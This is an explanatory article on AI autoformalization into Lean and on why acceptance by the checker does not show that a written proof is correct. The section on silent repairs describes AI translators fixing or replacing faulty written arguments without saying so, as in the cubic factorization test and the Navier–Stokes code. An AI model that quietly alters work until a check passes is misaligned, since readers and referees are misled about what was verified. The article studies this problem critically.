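# How AI translation into formal proof can hide errors in written mathematics, and what guards against it

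## Written proofs, formal proofs and the AI systems that translate between them

In autoformalization, an AI system translates written mathematics into code that a program called a proof assistant can check for logical errors. Lean is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians; others include Isabelle and Rocq (called Coq until 2025). When Lean accepts a piece of code, the theorem in that code holds, but the paper behind it may still be wrong. The AI system may have fixed a faulty argument or stated a slightly different theorem while translating, and Lean cannot flag either change because it checks only the code. This matters more than it did a few years ago because, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen point out in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), people increasingly use autoformalization to verify mathematical texts, including texts written by AI systems.

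### Proofs for readers and proofs for programs

A proof in a journal is an argument written for experts. Its author cites earlier papers, skips steps that a specialist will find obvious and leaves routine calculations to the reader. Before the journal publishes it, one or more referees (other mathematicians in the same field) read the argument and try to convince themselves that it holds, which can take months. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes the best-known case, the checking of Andrew Wiles's proof that no positive integers $a, b, c$ satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ for any $n > 2$. Wiles presented the proof in three lectures in June 1993. Several mathematicians began checking it, and after two months a question from one of them exposed a critical gap. Wiles spent a year repairing it, at first alone and then with Richard Taylor, a former student. The proof that appeared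 in 1995 ran to 129 pages.

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. No step can be skipped as obvious, so the number of steps is enormous and in practice a computer checks them. Thomas Hales wanted a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack equal spheres, because his original proof relied on computer calculations that were hard to verify by hand, and some mathematicians doubted it. The formal version took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines of code. Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, describes a similar case, the Liquid Tensor Experiment. Peter Scholze proposed this formalization in December 2020 to find out whether a proof was correct, and a team led by Johan Commelin completed it in July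 2022.

In those projects people did the translating, and a person who has to type in every step tends to notice where the argument fails. But people do not always follow the paper. Lee describes a project to formalize Maryna Viazovska's work on sphere packing in which the team knowingly replaced one technical part of the proof with a more direct argument for the same claim.

### A small theorem in Lean

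A textbook would prove in one line that the sum of two even integers is even: if $a = 2r$ and $b = 2s$, then $a + b = 2(r + s)$.

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem sum_of_evens (a b : ℤ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) : Even (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨r, hr⟩ := ha; obtain ⟨s, hs⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨r + s, by omega⟩
```

Everything from `theorem` up to `:=` is the formal statement. It introduces two integers, labels the assumptions that they are even as `ha` and `hb`, and puts the conclusion after the last free-standing colon. The two lines below it are the proof. The `obtain` commands unpack the assumptions to get the numbers $r$ and $s$, and `exact` supplies $r + s$ as the number that shows $a + b$ is even. Then `omega`, a built-in procedure for integer arithmetic, proves the small equation that remains.

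The definition of `Even` comes from mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, which the first line imports. Mathlib defines an even number as one of the form $r + r$. To know exactly what this theorem asserts, a reader has to look up that definition and any others it depends on. This takes a few seconds for even numbers, but for the objects in a research paper it can mean reading many definitions, some from mathlib and some new. Mathlib holds over 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems, by Hales's count. At least two maintainers must review each addition, according to *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* (2026).

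An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Lean has three standard axioms: `propext` makes logically equivalent statements equal, `Classical.choice` picks an element from anything nonempty, and `Quot.sound` makes related objects equal once they are grouped together (as 1 and 13 are the same hour on a 12-hour clock). Users can declare further axioms, and Lean does not check that these are true or even consistent. *Axioms*, a chapter of Lean's official manual, shows that declaring falsehood as an axiom allows a one-line proof that $2 = 5$. The command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, lists every axiom that the theorem relies on, directly or through other theorems.

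The keyword `sorry` stands in for a missing proof. If it replaces the two proof lines above, the file still compiles, with a warning. `sorry` is also an axiom, one from which anything follows, so it appears in the same list. It is meant for unfinished work. An author can write all the statements of a project first, leave `sorry` under each, and fill in the proofs later, and AI systems work this way too.

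### The kernel

Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type, roughly as a programming language treats 3 as an object of type "integer". Checking a proof means checking that the object has the type its author gave it. Commands like `obtain` and `omega`, called tactics, are programs that build the object. These programs can be long and complicated, and can have bugs.

The kernel is the small program that checks the finished proof object, which is written in a language with few constructions. It works out the object's type by fixed rules and accepts the theorem if that type matches the statement. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own checker, quotes the computer scientist Adam Chlipala on why this arrangement inspires confidence. He points out that a reader can ignore possible bugs in the search for a proof and rely only on the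 small checker. A buggy tactic or a guessing language model can fail to find a proof, but it cannot make the kernel accept a bad one. According to Lean's manual, Leonardo de Moura launched the project at Microsoft Research in 2013 with the aim of combining powerful automation with a small kernel that others could reimplement.

A formal check still relies on the logic being consistent, the hardware working, and the kernel being free of faults. Because a kernel is a program and can have faults, people have written independent ones. The kernel receives a formal statement and a formal proof, and its input does not include the journal article.

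### From written proof to formal proof, by machine

Researchers began using language models for this work in 2022, when Wu, Jiang and colleagues published *Autoformalization with Large Language Models*. They showed Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code, a few competition problems with their Isabelle versions and asked it to translate more. Of 150 translations, 38 were perfect. One success was an Olympiad problem that asks for a proof that no function $f$ from the non-negative integers to themselves satisfies $f(f(n)) = n + 1987$ for every $n$. Codex stated this correctly by assuming such a function and setting "False" as the thing to prove. The most common fault, found in 46 of the translations, was a mismatch between an ordinary notion and its formal counterpart, such as between "the greatest possible value" and Isabelle's function for a maximum.

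Wu and colleagues translated statements only. Later that year Jiang, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*, added proofs. Their method starts from a written proof, by a person or by a language model. Codex turns it into a formal sketch, a chain of intermediate claims with the justifications left out, and an automated prover tries to fill each gap. One of their examples is the inequality $10a \le 28a^2 + 1$. The written proof completes the square:

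$$28\left(a - \tfrac{5}{28}\right)^2 = 28a^2 - 10a + \tfrac{25}{28} \ge 0,$$

and since $25/28 < 1$ the result follows. The formal sketch goes through the same stages as separate claims, each with a comment quoting the written step it came from. On a test set of 244 competition problems the automated prover alone solved 20.9%, and with sketches from human proofs it solved 39.3%. With proofs from the best language model the figure was 38.9%, nearly as good, although nobody had checked those proofs. Jiang and colleagues are frank about this: the written proof "only needs to be *useful*" for producing a good sketch. It serves as a hint, and the formal proof at the end is what gets the score.

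Current systems add a loop in which the AI system submits its code to Lean, gets the errors back and tries again, often hundreds of times. *Paper2Lean* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system. The system consists of several agents, which are language models that use tools and work through many steps on their own.

1. The system converts the PDF to text. An agent picks out every definition, lemma and theorem, together with any written proof, and records which of them depend on which.
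2. For each item, an agent searches mathlib for suitable definitions and drafts a formal statement, with `sorry` for the proof. Another agent compares the draft with the paper and returns it for repair until it finds no mismatch. The system then freezes the statement.
3. A planning agent reads the written proof and breaks the goal into smaller ones. Helper lemmas go into the file, again with `sorry` under each.
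4. A proving agent tries to replace each `sorry` with a proof, and Lean runs the attempt. Lean applies tactics one at a time, and when one fails it returns an error that identifies it, as *ProofBridge* (2025) explains.
5. The error goes back to the agents, which revise the plan or the code and try again.
6. The system counts the item as proved when no `sorry`, no new axiom and no error remains.

Step 5 can be simple. In *Hilbert* (2025), another proving system, the correction prompt consists of the faulty code's error message and instructions to work out why the error occurs and supply corrected code without using `sorry` or changing the theorem statement. Paper2Lean also freezes the statement, but it may add an assumption if repeated attempts fail and the planning agent identifies that assumption as missing.

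Bai and colleagues ran the system on 20 papers in mathematical optimization, and every resulting project compiled without a `sorry`. Four human experts then compared the 494 formal items with the papers and judged 473 of them faithful, leaving 21 that compiled but were not judged faithful.

Bastounis and colleagues distinguish two jobs that are both called autoformalization. In the easier one, a faithful formal statement already exists, and the AI system only has to find a proof of it that Lean accepts. In the harder one, the system has to translate a whole text and keep its meaning throughout, and if the aim is to verify the written proofs, the formal proofs must correspond to them. The stopping rule in step 6 is a complete test for the easier job but only a partial one for the harder job. Paper2Lean has an agent that compares statements with the paper, but none of its agents is assigned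 to compare the finished formal proof with the written one.

In the case studies of *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026), compiler feedback mostly fixed faulty syntax, type mismatches and failures to find the right library theorem. Overall correctness improved most when human experts specified in advance which representations and assumptions the code had to respect. Without those specifications, agents would silently change the meaning of the original problem or weaken a theorem.

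Some teams therefore keep people involved. In *PaperFormalizer* (2026), the agent stops to ask the paper's author whenever a statement allows more than one reading or a repair would weaken a main result. In *Formalizing inverse problems in the age of AI* (2026), the researchers wrote the mathematical plan themselves and left all the Lean code to agents, which had to keep working until the code passed a set of automatic checks. The researchers also record, for each item, whether the formal version matches the plan and whether an author or only an agent compared the two.

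### How large these translations have become

In October 2026 the mathematician Scott Armstrong published instructions for formalizing research papers with ordinary $200 subscriptions to Claude and ChatGPT. In *Autoformalization is now very easy* (Armstrong, 2026), one agent directs up to twelve others. Most of these are cheap models that get about 80% of the work right, and stronger models correct the rest. His projects formalize both other people's theorems and his own papers. The table compares three of them with the Kepler project and the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic announced in September.

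| Formal proof | Lines of code | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture, by hand | about 500,000 | about 20 work-years | Hales |
| Caffarelli–Kohn–Nirenberg theorem on fluid flow | 414,000 | about 48 hours | Armstrong |
| Escauriaza–Seregin–Šverák and a related theorem on fluid flow | 208,000 | about 48 hours | Armstrong |
| 145-page paper by Armstrong and Vicol | 270,000 | about 36 hours | Armstrong |
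| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | 11 days | Anthropic |

For comparison, *FormaTheoria* (2026) puts mathlib at 1.9 million lines in 2025, and Hales puts it at 2.5 million in October 2026, written by more than 700 contributors since 2017. The Fermat proof alone is over five times that size. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that, excluding generated boilerplate, the proof has about 10.5 million lines, which contain 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 supporting lemmas. People occasionally commented on priorities, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. Claude agents wrote the other statements and usually checked one another's before trying to prove them, which caught several false ones early.

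Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads a separate human effort to formalize the theorem, compiled the code and ran a checking tool on it, which it passed. He reports in the Xena blog post *FLT* (2026) that compiling took nearly 20 times as long as compiling mathlib, on a machine with 96 processor cores. Hardly anyone will read a proof that long in full, but a reader can still study the one-line statement at the top and the mathlib definitions it uses.

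## What a successful check does and does not establish

When Lean accepts a formal proof, the kernel has found that one piece of code, the proof, establishes another, the statement. A reader who takes this as a reason to trust the paper needs three premises:

- **A.** The formal proof follows the written argument.
- **B.** The formal statement means what the written theorem means.
- **C.** The checker accepts only valid derivations.

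Premise C alone establishes that the formal statement is true. B and C together establish that the written theorem is true. It takes all three premises to establish that the written proof is correct.

The theorem about even integers shows how one premise can hold while another fails. Suppose the textbook had given the sum of $2r$ and $2s$ as $2rs$ instead of $2(r + s)$, which is wrong for $r = s = 1$. The theorem would still be true, an AI system could still produce the same Lean file, and Lean would accept it. Now suppose the textbook had falsely claimed that the sum of any two integers is even. A system that added the assumption that both integers are even would again produce the same file, so Lean would again accept it.

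A written proof can contain an error even if every line has a valid formal counterpart. The lines can match in form while a term has a different meaning in Lean, in which case the formal proof correctly proves a different claim.

In each of the following cases the checker accepts the code and the reader comes away with a false belief.

| Case | Premise that fails | What the check still establishes | What the reader wrongly believes |
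|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong written proof of a true theorem, with a correct formal proof | A | The theorem is true | The printed argument works |
| False written theorem, with a true formal statement in its place | B | The formal statement is true | The printed theorem is true |
| Faulty checker that accepts an invalid derivation | C | Nothing | Someone has proved the theorem |
| Correct written proof, with a correct but different formal proof | A | The theorem is true | Lean checked the printed argument |

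A reader who trusts a false theorem is also wrong about its argument, because a false theorem has no correct proof. If the printed and formal proofs are both correct but different, the formal proof adds no evidence for the printed one, because it would have passed even if the printed proof were wrong. A failed premise removes a reason to believe the paper, but it doesn't show that the paper is wrong. Bastounis and colleagues produced both cases in which A fails by giving ChatGPT short exercises, one of them about a cubic polynomial. They also report mismatches in the formal proof that accompanies OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper, but they don't claim that the paper's own argument is wrong.

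### From an accepted proof to a true statement

Premise C concerns both a program and a logic. The program has to apply Lean's rules correctly, and occasionally it has not. In July 2026, a kernel bug caused Lean to accept a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about whole numbers. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, attributes this to a fault in the implementation, not in Lean's underlying theory.

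Even a perfect kernel shows only that a statement is derivable from Lean's axioms by Lean's rules. Concluding that the statement is true also requires trusting those axioms and rules. Logicians already knew that Lean's logic is consistent exactly if ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is consistent together with the assumption that there are infinitely many strongly inaccessible cardinals. These are infinite sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. Bresolin and Mamino (2026) proved a closer connection in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*. Lean and the extended set theory prove the same statements of second-order arithmetic, which are about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers and can express much of number theory and analysis. Anyone who accepts the extended set theory therefore has no separate reason to distrust Lean's logic for these statements.

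### From the formal statement to the written theorem

Lean cannot test premise B, because that requires comparing the formal statement with a claim in ordinary language. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, Lean can establish that someone has proved a statement, but not that it is the intended one. The statement's name doesn't establish this either. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* points out that anyone can define a complicated formula and call it `TheRiemannHypothesis`. Mathlib's maintainers have checked its statements of some famous theorems and conjectures, including Fermat's Last Theorem. For a theorem that mathlib does not state, a Lean expert has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim.

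Using more checkers does not help catch a misstated theorem. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) submitted a deliberately misstated version of the Goldbach conjecture, and its proof passed all six kernel checks.

But a successful proof can sometimes be indirect evidence that the statement is correct. In the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard discusses the company Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The definitions that the statement depends on take up around 5,600 lines of an AI-generated library. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. He thinks the strongest evidence by far that the statement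 is correct is that Axiom's system proved it. An error in one of those definitions would probably have made the statement false, and so impossible to prove. This reasoning is much weaker when an error would make the theorem easier to prove, for example by adding an assumption.

### Finding a proof and translating a text

Bastounis and colleagues distinguish two jobs, which leave different premises open. In the easier job, finding a proof of a statement that is already faithful, premise B holds from the start and the kernel verifies C, so success shows that the theorem is true. Premise A is not part of the stopping rule, because any valid proof will do.

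When the written proof is wrong, a formal draft that reproduces the error will never pass the check, so the system can succeed only by departing from the text. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the procedure therefore gives the system an incentive to find a different proof.

Translating a whole text is the harder job. It includes B, and also A if the aim is to verify the written proofs. Acceptance by Lean certifies neither, and a translation that asserts something different counts as a failure even if that assertion is provable. Sometimes the text should be left untranslated, because it refers to a number that does not exist and any code that compiles would change the text's meaning.

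Bastounis and colleagues argue that having an AI system translate the accepted Lean proof back into English, then comparing the result with the paper, would not by itself establish premise A. Someone would still have to show that the English version is faithful to the Lean proof, which again requires comparing formal and ordinary language, and that its reasoning matches the original.

### When a formal proof follows a written one

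Lean cannot detect premise A because its kernel treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, a principle called proof irrelevance. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (Mao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a proposition from Euclid's *Elements*: if a triangle $ABC$ has equal angles at $B$ and $C$, then the sides $AB$ and $AC$ are equal. Euclid argues by contradiction. If the sides are unequal, let $AB$ be the longer one, and mark the point $D$ on it so that $DB$ equals $AC$. By an earlier proposition, triangle $DBC$ then equals triangle $ACB$, which is absurd because $DBC$ is only a part of $ACB$.

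Mao and colleagues compare three Lean proofs of this. One matches the triangle with its own mirror image and uses none of Euclid's steps. Another, from an earlier project, keeps the overall shape of his argument, but covers both cases where he treats only one and leaves many of his sentences for an automated tactic to prove. The third, their own, follows his argument sentence by sentence. Lean's kernel accepts all three and does not distinguish between them.

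To pin down what makes the last one faithful, they split a written proof into segments and require that

1. the segments, in order, make up the whole written proof;
2. each segment makes a single assertion, possibly under some assumptions;
3. the formal version of each assertion and assumption means the same as the written one;
4. the formal assertions come in the same order as the written ones;
5. any proposition that a segment cites appears in the formal proof before the step it supports.

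Scripts can check the first, fourth and fifth conditions, but human experts have to check the second and third. Condition 3 is premise B applied to every sentence of the proof, not only to the theorem. *FaithSieve* (2026), a system for grading written proofs with Lean's help, relies on a similar requirement, that a formal result is strong evidence about a written step only if it concerns that same step and expresses it faithfully.

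Mao and colleagues describe their conditions as necessary but not sufficient, and they argue that complete faithfulness is impossible. Written proofs leave out details that a formal proof needs in order to compile. Premise A therefore has to allow additions, and it is hard to tell when an addition fills a gap and when it repairs a mistake.

Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, use the name "Standard View" for the claim that an ordinary proof is correct if someone could turn it into a formal one. Its defenders disagree about how much work the translation may involve. Yacin Hamami requires it to be routine, while Jeremy Avigad allows for more, including the correction of errors. On Avigad's reading, a successful translation does not show that the written proof was free of errors. Tanswell (2015), in *A Problem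 with the Dependence of Informal Proofs on Formal Proofs*, argues that every written proof has many different formal counterparts, so there is no single formal proof to compare a translation with.

The conditions of Mao and colleagues suggest a workable reading of premise A that avoids both problems. Many formal proofs can satisfy it, but each must contain every written assertion and derive it from what the author was entitled to use at that point. The translator may add steps between the assertions but may not replace any of them. On this reading, a wrong step becomes a formal claim that cannot be proved, so the translation stops where the written argument fails. When Mao and colleagues applied their method to the first three books of the *Elements*, they identified at least 52 gaps in the proofs, including two genuine mistakes in the translated text. A system free to use any valid proof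 would not have needed to report them.

Together, the three premises establish only correctness. Weatherall and Wolfson argue that a proof can be formally correct but of little use to mathematicians, and that some failed proofs have been exceptionally valuable.

### Pollack's two questions and a third

Premises B and C go back at least to the 1990s. In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, Pollack (1997) imagined giving a reader some computer files said to contain a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and asked how the reader could come to believe the theorem on that evidence.

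Robert Pollack split the problem of whether to believe a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into two questions. The first, "Is it a theorem?", asks whether the files contain a valid derivation in the stated logic. A machine can answer this, and a reader who doubts the machine can recheck the files with a simple program short enough to read and understand. The second, "What theorem is it?", asks whether the formal statement really is Fermat's Last Theorem. A machine can't answer this because the theorem it would have to compare the formal statement with is stated informally. The reader has to study the assumptions, the formal statement and every definition behind it, but can skip the lemmas. Pollack thought this was no harder than working out what a theorem in a journal article asserts.

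Pollack was partly replying to De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, who argued in 1979 that mathematicians come to trust a proof gradually, through a social process, whereas they can only accept a machine-checked proof on blind faith or disbelieve it. He agreed about the social process but thought formal proofs could go through it too, because different people can recheck the files independently and discuss what the statement means.

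"Is it a theorem?" corresponds to premise C and "What theorem is it?" to premise B. Pollack had no question for premise A, because his reader has only the files and wants to believe only the theorem. In his scheme, a written argument would count as explanation, which can help people construct a formal proof or understand its statement but does not affect whether the proof is correct.

Current guidance has the same scope. Buzzard's post lists four questions to ask about any Lean project: whether the formal statement matches the informal one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves the theorem as stated, and whether it exploits a kernel bug. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* quotes these questions and applies them to its own files. The Lean Language Reference lists the assumptions that remain after its strictest check, and these concern the logic, the checking software and the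 statement.

A reader of a paper has a third question, which is whether the formal proof is the same proof as the one in the paper. This question is also informal, but it takes far more work to answer because the reader can no longer skip the lemmas. To compare Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with a written one, a reader would have to look for the counterpart of each written step among more than half a million lemmas. Pollack thought that "What theorem is it?" might stop being a problem in the distant future, once mathematicians state all new conjectures using accepted formal definitions. The third question would remain as long as they also publish arguments in ordinary language.

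## When the translator corrects a wrong proof without saying so

A silent repair is a correction that an AI system makes to a written proof during translation without telling the reader. The system replaces a wrong or missing step with a correct one and Lean accepts the result, but the paper still contains the mistake. This can happen because the system revises its code only until Lean accepts it. When a false step makes a draft fail, a human translator could write to the author or look for a way around the problem. The AI system can only succeed by finding a way around it, because the procedure would count stopping to report the mistake as a failure.

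### A cubic with the wrong factors

Bastounis and colleagues tested this on GPT-6 Astra Ultra in ChatGPT, using a theorem from school algebra. Let $p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$. Then $p(x) \ge 0$ for every real number $x \ge -1$.

They supplied a written proof that is wrong. It gives the roots of $p$ as $-1$, with multiplicity two, and $1$, with multiplicity one, which means that the factor $x + 1$ appears twice and the factor $x - 1$ once. It concludes that

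$$p(x) = (x-1)(x+1)^2 \ge 0,$$

on the grounds that both factors are nonnegative when $x \ge -1$.

The claimed factorization has the right roots but swaps their multiplicities. At $x = 0$ the polynomial equals $1$, while the claimed product equals $(-1)(1)^2 = -1$. The claim about the factors is also wrong, because $x - 1$ is negative for every $x$ below $1$. The two errors do not cancel out, because if the claimed factorization were correct, $p$ would be negative everywhere between $-1$ and $1$ and the theorem would be false.

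The correct factorization is $p(x) = (x-1)^2(x+1)$. The square is never negative, and $x + 1$ is nonnegative when $x \ge -1$, so the theorem holds.

The user in this test asked ChatGPT to write the argument as a Lean proof and to provide code that compiles. No answer could do both. ChatGPT found the correct multiplicities and returned a correct Lean proof. A proof of this kind needs only a few lines:

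```lean
import Mathlib

example (x : ℝ) (hx : -1 ≤ x) : 0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have h : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [h]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg _) (by linarith)
```

The `have` line states the factorization, and `ring`, a tactic for algebraic identities, proves it. The last line multiplies two nonnegative quantities. `ring` would fail if the `have` line used the factorization from the written proof. The code above differs from a faithful draft mainly in which factor carries the exponent, and nothing in it shows that the written factorization was different. Someone who has the written proof and is told only that the Lean version compiles has no reason to look for a mistake.

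### A correct proof replaced by another

The procedure also lets a system discard a correct argument. The second test by Bastounis and colleagues used the theorem that $\operatorname{tr}(A^2) \ge 0$ for every real symmetric matrix $A$. The trace, $\operatorname{tr}$, is the sum of the diagonal entries, and a matrix is symmetric if $a_{ij} = a_{ji}$ for all $i$ and $j$.

The written proof changes to coordinates in which $A$ is diagonal, with its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ on the diagonal. This is possible for every real symmetric matrix and does not affect the trace, so $\operatorname{tr}(A^2) = \sum_i \lambda_i^2$, which cannot be negative. ChatGPT's Lean proof leaves out the change of coordinates and works with the original entries:

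$$\operatorname{tr}(A^2) = \sum_{i,j} a_{ij}a_{ji} = \sum_{i,j} a_{ij}^2 \ge 0.$$

The matrix $\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$ has eigenvalues $3$ and $-1$, so the written proof computes the trace of its square as $9 + 1 = 10$. The Lean proof adds the squares of the four entries, $1 + 4 + 4 + 1$, and also gets $10$.

The written proof depends on two facts that the Lean proof never uses: that a symmetric matrix can be made diagonal in this way, and that doing so doesn't change the trace. If the author had misapplied either one, ChatGPT could have returned the same code. Bastounis and colleagues call the Lean proof completely different, which seems a little strong, since it drops one step, a helpful simplification, and also ends with a sum of squares.

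### The Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids, and whether their smooth solutions can break down was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on September 8, 2026, announced that they can. A smooth fluid that starts at rest can, under a smooth force, reach unbounded speed in a finite time while its energy stays finite. An unreleased model found the argument after about 88 hours of work by many agents. A different model, GPT-6 Astra, took another 17 hours to produce and verify the Lean version. OpenAI released the paper and the code together.

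OpenAI's system has proved the theorem, and Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows it to be true. They compared parts of the paper with the code to see whether Lean had checked the paper's argument, and they describe two places where it had not. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong.

**Four derivatives or five.** Lemma 8.6 of the paper concerns functions on a torus, which here means a square with opposite edges joined, so that the functions repeat in both directions. Given a function $F$ with average zero, the problem is to find another function with average zero whose rate of change in one fixed direction is $F$. The paper calls the solution $N^{-1}F$ and bounds its size:

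$$\text{Paper:}\quad \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le C_m \|F\|_{C^{m+4}} \qquad\qquad \text{Lean:}\quad \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le K_m \|F\|_{C^{m+5}}$$

Here $\|G\|_{C^r}$ is the largest absolute value of $G$ and its derivatives up to order $r$, and the constants $C_m$ and $K_m$ do not depend on $F$. The paper uses $m + 4$ derivatives of $F$ to control $m$ derivatives of the solution, while the Lean theorem uses $m + 5$.

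The numbers come from writing $F$ as a sum of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers $k = (k_1, k_2)$. Waves with larger $k$ oscillate faster.

- Solving the equation means dividing each wave by a multiple of $(\sqrt2 - 1)k_1 + k_2$. This number is never zero, except for the constant wave, which $F$ lacks. But it can be small, and dividing by it can enlarge the wave by a factor of up to about $|k|$.
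- Taking $m$ derivatives of the solution enlarges it by up to $m$ more factors of about $|k|$.
- Each derivative of $F$ with a known bound makes up for one such factor.

With $m + 4$ derivatives of $F$, the terms shrink like $|k|^{-3}$. In two dimensions such a sum is finite if the power is greater than 2, so four extra derivatives are enough and three are not. The Lean proof instead relies on a general lemma that uses four derivatives to make the sum finite, plus one for the division, so its terms shrink like $|k|^{-4}$.

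The Lean bound is weaker because it requires more information about $F$ and can be much larger. For a wave that oscillates 100 times across the torus, the fifth extra derivative multiplies the right-hand side by about 628, apart from the constants. Bastounis and colleagues found the same requirement of $m+5$ derivatives in other parts of the code. The Lean theorem closest to the lemma does not establish the bound that the paper states. The calculation above suggests that the paper is right on this point and that the Lean proof just uses more derivatives than necessary. A reader can work this out from the paper's argument, but not from Lean's acceptance of the code.

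**The pressure bound.** The second mismatch, in inequality (10.19), goes further because the method changes too. It belongs to a proof that two solutions of the same fluid problem must be identical. Let $w$ be the difference between their velocities and $\pi$ the difference between their pressures, so that the goal is to show $w = 0$. Since the fluid fills all of space, the paper works with a cutoff function $\chi_R$, which equals 1 up to a distance $R$ from the center and falls smoothly to 0 farther out. This leaves a term $I_R$, the integral of $\pi\, w\cdot\nabla\chi_R$, which measures the effect of pressure in the region where the cutoff falls. Both proofs have to bound it:

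$$\text{Paper:}\quad |I_R| \le C_T\left(\frac{B_R^{3/2} + B_R^{1/2}}{R} + \frac{B_R^{3/4}}{R^{7/4}}\right)$$

$$\text{Lean:}\quad |I_R| \le C_T\left(\frac{(1+\sqrt{B_R})(R\,A_R + 1)}{R^2} + \frac{B_R^{3/4}}{R^{7/4}}\right)$$

Here $B_R$ measures how large $w$ is in the region that the cutoff keeps, $A_R$ measures how steeply $w$ varies there, and $C_T$ is a constant that does not depend on $R$. The two bounds agree only in their last terms, and only the Lean bound involves $A_R$. The paper also bounds $B_R$ in terms of $A_R$, but recovering the paper's bound from the Lean one would require a bound on $A_R$ in terms of $B_R$.

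The difference comes from how the two proofs handle pressure, which depends on the velocities through operators called Riesz transforms. The paper cites a standard theorem about how much these operators can enlarge a function. The Lean proof instead moves the operators onto another part of the integral and bounds the result by its gradient, using a Sobolev inequality. It then needs only a simpler fact about the operators, which follows easily from Fourier analysis. The gradient introduces $A_R$. The Lean result is stronger in one respect, since it holds at every time in the interval rather than at almost every time, as in the paper.

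Convenience is a likely reason for this change. Lee points out that people who formalize by hand do the same when a proof depends on theorems that are harder to formalize than the main result. Nothing in the comparison suggests that GPT-6 Astra found a mistake in the paper and worked around it, but the Lean code would look the same if it had.

Two mismatches in a paper of more than 120 pages do not show how common such mismatches are. Bastounis and colleagues found these two with help from ChatGPT. They told it that they were concerned about unfaithful translation and asked it to point out discrepancies, and it answered in about three minutes each time. They write that checking such answers by hand against the paper and the code was delicate and very time-consuming. From a preliminary look, they also expect substantial mismatches in OpenAI's companion paper on the Euler equations, which describe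 fluids without viscosity. OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly.

OpenAI could fairly answer that it never promised a line-by-line translation. The description of its code, which Bastounis and colleagues quote, calls it a formalization of "the results presented in" the two papers, and a result can have many proofs. Press reports were less precise. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* described the code as a formalization "of the argument". Scientific American reported OpenAI's statement that Lean had certified the proof, and added that this "all but guarantees its correctness". That is right about the theorem and the formal proof, but readers could easily take it to cover the paper as well.

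### An earlier warning

Researchers noticed such corrections well before models could translate whole papers. *Don't Trust* (Zhou, Staats and colleagues, 2024) used autoformalization to choose among a language model's answers to school mathematics problems. The model wrote 64 solutions to each problem. For each solution, a model translated the question and proposed answer into a formal statement in Isabelle, and turned the solution into a formal sketch for an automated prover to complete, as Jiang and colleagues had done. The method then chose the most common answer among the solutions that passed. On a set of grade-school word problems, this raised the share of correct answers from 67.2% with an ordinary majority vote to 79.4%.

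Zhou and colleagues warned that language models "can erroneously translate incorrect statements into correct ones", sometimes by changing a formula. In one of their examples, the problem is to find the positive roots of $x^2 - 4 = 0$. The answer $\pm 2$ is wrong, but if the translation leaves out "positive", the answer becomes correct and the prover can verify it.

The method uses two filters to catch such cases. The first replaces the conclusion of the formal statement with "False" and has the prover try to prove the result. If the prover succeeds, the assumptions contradict each other and would allow a proof of anything, so the method discards the statement. The second prompts the language model to judge whether the formal statement is a faithful translation, and discards the statement if "no" is more likely than "yes". This filter can reject good translations and miss bad ones. Both filters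 helped a little. The method solved 31.9% of number theory problems with both, 30.7% without the first and 30.0% without the second.

Both filters examine the statement, and neither compares the formal proof with the written solution. Yet Zhou and colleagues treat a written solution as verified once its formal version passes, which can be weak evidence. In another of their experiments, the prover worked from the formal statements alone. The method still solved 29.2% of the number theory problems, and its algebra score fell only from 61.8% to 60.7%. For most of the problems it solved, the prover probably did not need the written argument and could have succeeded whether that argument was right or wrong. This does no harm when the goal is to choose an answer, but it is a problem when someone, such as a teacher or referee, wants to know whether the solution itself is sound.

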